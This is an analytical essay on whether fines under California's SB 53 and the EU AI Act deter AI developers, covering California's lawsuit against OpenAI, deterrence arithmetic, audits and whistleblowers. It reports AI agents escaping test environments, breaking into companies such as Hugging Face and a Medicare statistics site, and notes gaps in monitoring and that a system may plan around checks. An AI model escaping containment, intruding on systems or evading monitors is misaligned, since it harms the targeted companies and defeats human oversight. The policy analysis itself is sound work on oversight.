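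The suit does not appear to rely on SB 53. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, and the opening paragraphs, which outline the case, do not mention SB 53. But the unfair-competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so the state could in principle use it to argue that OpenAI also broke another statute.

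The older laws suit the state's case better. Under them, the state does not have to show that anybody was injured, as it would to prove that OpenAI had failed to report a loss of control under SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. The unfair-competition law allows penalties of only $2,500 per violation, but violations can add up quickly when a company has very many customers. The state is also seeking an injunction, which could change how OpenAI tests its models.

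According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This count does not measure how dangerous the incidents were, since an agent that leaves its test environment and reads a public web page might count the same as one that attacks a company.

In its complaint, the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation, partly by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state subpoenaed documents and says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations, but the state's description resembles a Euronews report that the AI Office in Brussels found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient.

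On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI had earlier said that it learned it had lost control of the agents in the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state treats that as evidence of poor monitoring. Poor monitoring also weakens deterrence, because no fine, however large, can make a company promptly report an accident it has not noticed.

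The penalty in SB 53 remains unused, but California's attorney general, who could have sought it, has brought a serious lawsuit against OpenAI. A count of fines under SB 53 would miss this case. The lawsuit gives other developers a reason to fear the attorney general that does not depend on SB 53. If their managers react as those of American paper mills did, a penalty for OpenAI would matter more to them than the announcement of the suit.

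### What companies did before and after the investigations

No company is known to have paid a fine, so all of the companies' conduct so far came before any penalty. But what they did when the penalties existed only in law can still be separated from what they did after officials began asking questions.

| Period | What the authorities were doing | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to July 2026 | EU duties applied without enforcement powers; SB 53 took effect in January | OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU code; many developers published little or nothing about training data; OpenAI did not report the RubyGems accident |
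| August to mid-September 2026 | The Commission gained its powers, sent its first requests and spoke of recalls | OpenAI let an outside group investigate the Hugging Face attack, disclosed more cases and adopted a new procedure for reporting incidents faster |
| Mid-September to November 2026 | The Commission reportedly sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic; California sued OpenAI | Six large companies signed a White House accord on controls and audits; OpenAI apologised to Australia and announced four outside evaluators |

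Companies disclosed more and accepted more outside scrutiny after the summer of 2026 than before it. The investigations may have contributed, but the accidents had also created other pressures. Journalists and independent researchers were looking for further cases, current and former employees were voicing alarm in public, and the companies whose systems had been harmed wanted explanations. Any of these might have led to the same disclosures without the investigations.

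The timing rules out some explanations for OpenAI's actions. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, two days after the Commission sent its first requests. OpenAI must have agreed to the investigation before then, so the requests cannot have been why it agreed, although the Commission's new powers might have been. Similarly, OpenAI could hardly have recruited four evaluators on the day California sued, but it knew by then that the state was investigating and may have wanted something to announce.

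Publicity seems to explain some disclosures better than the law does. Google waited nearly two months, until the Wall Street Journal asked for comment, to tell the public that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and it sent the notice to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Fischer and Presta point out that no American federal law clearly requires companies to report such escapes. The federal law against hacking is also a weak threat, because it requires proof that somebody intended the intrusion.

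The companies also chose steps that left them a good deal of control. OpenAI adopted its own new procedure, and the signatories accepted the White House accord voluntarily. The authorities say they lacked detailed information about particular accidents, which could be used against a company in court. New York's employers and the signatories of the White House promises also disclosed least where disclosure was risky.

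The AI Office could learn more about its own effect by measuring how long companies take to report accidents after discovering them. It could publish the typical delay before and after August 2026 without naming anyone. A shorter delay would be some evidence that the powers had made a difference, though the figures would leave out accidents that companies never report.

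## Which findings carry over to AI developers

Most of the evidence on dormant sanctions comes from organisations that change slowly and do harm that is usually reversible. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes supervising AI laboratories by contract, argues that each familiar analogy fails for frontier AI in some respect. Peer review is too slow, a bank supervisor's authority stops at the border, and nobody can recall a model's weights once others have copies. So a finding about paper mills or hospitals may apply to some features of the AI industry but not others.

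### A handful of famous firms

In Grabosky and Braithwaite's survey, none of the nine Australian agencies that oversaw fifty or fewer companies had prosecuted anyone. The AI Office is in a similar position, since it sent its first questions to about 30 companies, so we should expect it to settle most cases in conversation and fine very rarely. One reason, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), is that concentrated industries lobby, hire former regulators and influence the wording of rules. The paper also warns of the opposite danger, that a regulator with great power over a few laboratories could retaliate against those out of political favour, as ABC accused the FCC of doing.

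California's attorney general sued OpenAI less than a year after SB 53 took effect, which seems to contradict the Australian pattern. The difference may be because he enforces the law against all kinds of businesses and does not depend on good relations with AI companies. If so, general law enforcers will penalise AI developers sooner than specialist AI regulators will.

AI developers would probably know much more about each other's penalties than did the American factory managers whom Thornton and colleagues telephoned, most of whom remembered other firms' fines only vaguely. There are so few AI developers that every legal department would study a fine on one of them within days. The finding that fining one firm deters others should therefore carry over, and the effect may be stronger.

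Bluffing AI developers should be harder, though. In Kreps and Wilson's model, each firm decides only once whether to break the rule. A developer that releases several models a year faces the same authority each time. If it learns early that the authority will not act, it can use that knowledge at every later release, so it has more reason than a one-time violator to test the threat.

### Violations that developers themselves miss

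Clinical trials were informative because outsiders could count the missing results, and outsiders can check compliance with some AI duties just as easily. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, and promised in it to give each new model a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the company's major releases since then had come with the tiers. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times during the year. OpenAI, which had assessed the models under an older framework of its own, replied that it was confident it had complied. According to The Midas Project, the older framework does not cover loss of control.

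Incidents inside a company's tests are much harder to count, even for the company. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 per cent of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases, and that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. When the research group Transluce compiled its own data, it moved the earliest known agent activity back from May to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025. Norwegian officials could find unreported violations by visiting the importer, but an AI developer may have no complete record for inspectors to check.

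Penalties will probably improve developers' published documents well before they improve what happens during testing. Reported accidents should rise as monitoring gets better, even if companies are becoming more careful. A regulator that fined companies for each accident they reported would give them a reason to monitor less.

### A fine worth eleven days' revenue

Small fines were enough to improve compliance at American paper mills, but an AI developer can gain far more by cutting corners. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing for its share sale (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), Anthropic's core plan is to automate AI research, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. OpenAI said its stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*,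 2026).

Whether a penalty deters depends partly on how much the developer saves by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping a safety step. A $1 million penalty, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation, would not deter a firm that cares only about its average profit, even if the firm were certain to pay. The state would have to prove more than ten violations for the penalties to exceed the saving. If the developer has a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent comes to $600 million. The safety step is then worthwhile for the firm if the chance of paying that fine is above 10/600, or about 1.7 per cent.

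OpenAI's revenue gives figures on either side of that. It was $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), so the 3 per cent maximum would be about $392 million and the break-even probability about 2.6 per cent. By August 2026 revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). On $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion and the break-even probability about 0.8 per cent.

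However, 3 per cent of a year's turnover is about eleven days' revenue for a company of any size. If skipping the step saved a developer $300 million by bringing a release forward, a maximum fine of $600 million would deter it only if it saw at least a 50 per cent chance of paying that fine. If the saving were $700 million, even a certain fine would not deter it. So the EU's penalty looks large enough to make companies take cheap precautions but too small, by itself, to make them accept a long delay.

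A violation also costs the company money in other ways once people know about it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that can charge business customers more for a safer model, because safety problems cost those customers money too. The company may also face higher insurance premiums and lawsuits. The Iowa Attorney General, leading a coalition of 15 states, has said that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

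Suppose these costs are $60 million in lost business, $30 million in litigation and $10 million in insurance, or $100 million in total. Let *d* be the chance that the violation becomes known and *q* the chance that the authority then imposes the full $600 million. The developer's expected loss, in millions of dollars, is *d* × (100 + 600*q*). To deter the violation, this loss has to exceed the $10 million the developer saves by committing it.

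| Chance that the violation becomes known | Chance of a fine needed if the fine is the only cost | Chance needed with $100 million in other costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 83% | 67% |
| 5% | 33% | 17% |
| 10% | 17% | 0% |

In the last row, the developer only breaks even by skipping the step, even if the fine is never imposed, because the other costs cancel the saving. If the fine is SB 53's $1 million instead of $600 million, it hardly matters in any row, and nearly all the deterrence comes from the other costs. Raising the chance of discovery from 5 to 10 per cent also deters more than doubling the fine would. But the developer can avoid the other costs by hiding the violation as well as by preventing it.

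The common worry that firms could not pay large penalties seems not to apply to the major AI developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that they would be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and argues that competition for market dominance is the bigger problem. OpenAI's investors tolerated a $21 billion loss in 2025, which a $392 million fine would have increased by about 2 per cent.

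### Companies that governments want to succeed

Withdrawing a widely used AI model, like closing a hospital, would hurt bystanders, because it would disrupt every business that had built a product on it. The largest developers are also American, so a European fine could lead to a dispute between governments. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes US federal policy as aimed mainly at economic competitiveness through rapid development.

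Cornelißen notes that a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents for the first time. The threat is more believable against a new model with few users, or one whose predecessor is still available, than against a developer's main product. The Commission will probably not recall a main product unless a disaster has already turned the public against it.

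Even moderate fines may be hard to justify. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that no system of rules can prevent every failure, so regulators struggle to defend stringent penalties for isolated failures. A company that followed a regulator's published guidance may only have to correct the fault for the future. If AI regulators behave the same way, a developer will be best protected from fines if it can show that it took the recommended precautions, whether or not they worked.

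### When the first violation does the damage

The rules on clinical trials and emergency care largely forgive a first violation that the offender corrects. The same leniency would be reasonable for a missing AI safety document but dangerous for a failure to contain a model, because a later correction can't undo the theft of the model's weights.

SB 53 relies heavily on reports made after an incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho (2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*) that the governor should have signed his original bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, that bill would have required safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

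For the most serious risks, a record of successful corrections would be weak evidence that the law was working. An authority would have to penalise missing precautions before anyone was hurt, which is politically harder because there is no victim to point to. It would probably do so only for precautions that the law or the company had spelled out in advance.

### Rules younger than the evidence

A company can learn how an authority behaves only after enough cases. The paper mill study drew on nine years of records, and AI rules may change sooner than that. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, while a House draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. Gao notes that European lawmakers have postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December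 2027.

Developers will have to judge a new penalty by the authority's general reputation. They may learn more about California's attorney general from a forceful case under an old consumer law than from several years without a case under SB 53. A company that expects Congress to override a state law may also put off expensive changes, because the penalty might no longer exist by the time anyone sought it.

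### The dispute over early penalties

The case for patience starts from the idea that officials still have much to learn from developers, which is also the idea behind "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues add that California's first decisions, such as how to sort incident reports, will shape its approach for years. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A regulator that needs companies to explain their technology has good reason to avoid penalties that would discourage them from doing so.

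The best evidence that penalties can make companies withhold information comes from cyber insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how companies that fear being sued let lawyers lead the response to an incident. The findings of the technical investigation then stay secret because they could help prove negligence, so other companies cannot learn from them. The paper says there is no reason to expect AI to be different. But this evidence concerns lawsuits more than regulators' fines, and the paper still calls for mandatory disclosure along with government "sticks".

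Brando Benifei has called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, told Forlini that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through". Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must rest on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Kreps and Wilson's reputation model supports the case for more active enforcement.

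Companies will not necessarily conclude from a first year without fines that none will come. They learn almost nothing from it if the authority knew of no clear violation or was still investigating, but a great deal if the authority left alone a public violation that nobody could reasonably dispute. OpenAI's missing risk tiers may be close to such a case, though the company denies breaking the law.

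Economic models add less to the dispute than they seem to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that weak safety standards can backfire if they apply only to the firms that adapt an AI model for particular uses. Adequate standards for both those firms and the AI model's creator can leave all of them better off, because each can count on the other's effort. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that audits and fines raise spending on safety, though they may slow the adoption of AI. But the first paper assumes strict penalties for non-compliance and the second assumes perfect enforcement, so neither can show what happens when companies doubt that they will be penalized.

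Much of the disagreement disappears if the authority punishes companies that hide violations and is lenient with those that disclose them. American paper mills kept reporting their violations after a neighbouring mill was fined, probably because falsifying a report could mean prison. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a "safe harbor" of this kind, in which a company that finds a violation through systematic audits, reports it promptly and corrects it can receive a reduced penalty or none. The safe harbor excludes certain serious cases and cases of bad faith. It should probably also exclude repeated violations, or a developer could keep reporting the same accident every month without penalty.

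There is a good case for early penalties when a company files late, ignores a formal question or gives a false answer. The case for fining the first company that honestly reports an accident is much weaker.

### Which designs would help

Small automatic fines for late filings would suit this approach best. The FDA has to prove its case before it can fine a sponsor. A fine that applied automatically from the day after a deadline would shift that burden to the company, which would have to appeal to avoid paying. The fine could be small because filing costs little, but even the $250,000 a day in the Schatz–Warner bill would be only about three minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. A company could avoid the fine by filing an empty document on time, so the rule would need to list what the document must contain.

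The authority needs even fewer resources to publish warnings. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites research that found injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings, and that AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public. Warnings might work especially well on OpenAI and Anthropic while they prepare to sell shares to the public. Warnings have less effect once a company is used to being listed, as the campaigners who wrote to sponsors of overdue trials found.

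Random audits could reveal violations that reports and complaints miss. Suppose agents leave their test environment in 2 per cent of a developer's test runs and the developer reports none of these escapes. An auditor who examined 200 runs chosen at random would have a 98 per cent chance of picking at least one escape (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). If agents escaped in only one run in 10,000, the chance would be 2 per cent, so audits suit common faults much better than rare disasters. The auditor also has to recognise an escape in the records, and *Who Can Say No?* warns that an AI system may be able to read a check and plan around it.

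A whistleblower can reveal a rare event that a sample would miss, if someone inside the company noticed it. SB 53 forbids retaliation and requires anonymous reporting channels (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer who is unsure whether the law covers her job will probably keep quiet, so a wider definition of who qualifies might achieve more than a larger fine.

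Regulators also need steps between sending a letter and withdrawing a model from the market. California used its existing powers to take some. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that the state announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September. The lawsuit followed in November. An order to stop one kind of test until the company had fixed a fault would be a useful further step, because it would delay the developer, which values time more than money, without affecting its customers. OpenAI has shown that such a pause is possible by suspending some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security.

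*Who Can Say No?* also proposes that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers require supervision as a condition of doing business. That could bind a developer where the law is weak. But the paper acknowledges that a contract is least binding when it is most needed, because a laboratory told to stop work it has spent years on can withdraw or move abroad.

### Predictions that could be checked

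If the findings about dormant sanctions do carry over, several things should happen in the next two or three years.

| Prediction | How to check it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office's first fine will be for a missing, late or false answer | Its published decisions | A first fine for managing risks badly |
| The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois will make reports faster but not much more numerous | Reports before and after January 2027 | A large rise in reports with no change in monitoring or definitions |
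| After a first large fine, other developers will report accidents faster for about a year, and then more slowly again | The time from discovery to report, by quarter | No change, or a lasting one |
| The EU will not recall any developer's main model by the end of 2028 | The Commission's orders | A recall without a prior disaster |

Some of the data should be available soon, because California must publish annual summaries of incident reports and whistleblower reports from January 2027, as ZwillGen notes. The summaries will be hard to interpret unless the state also says how much of their testing the companies monitored.

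The most useful prediction is that if a clear and public breach of SB 53 goes unpunished, developers will publish less of what they have promised, or promise less in the next version of their frameworks. Researchers could list every checkable promise in each framework as it stood in 2026, such as a risk tier for every new model, and record at each release whether the company had kept it. They should count promises rather than companies, because with only ten developers, a fall from ten compliant companies to eight could easily be chance. They should keep the 2026 list fixed so that a company can't improve its score by deleting a promise. If developers were still keeping nearly all of those promises two years after an unpunished breach, something other than the fine would have to explain it.
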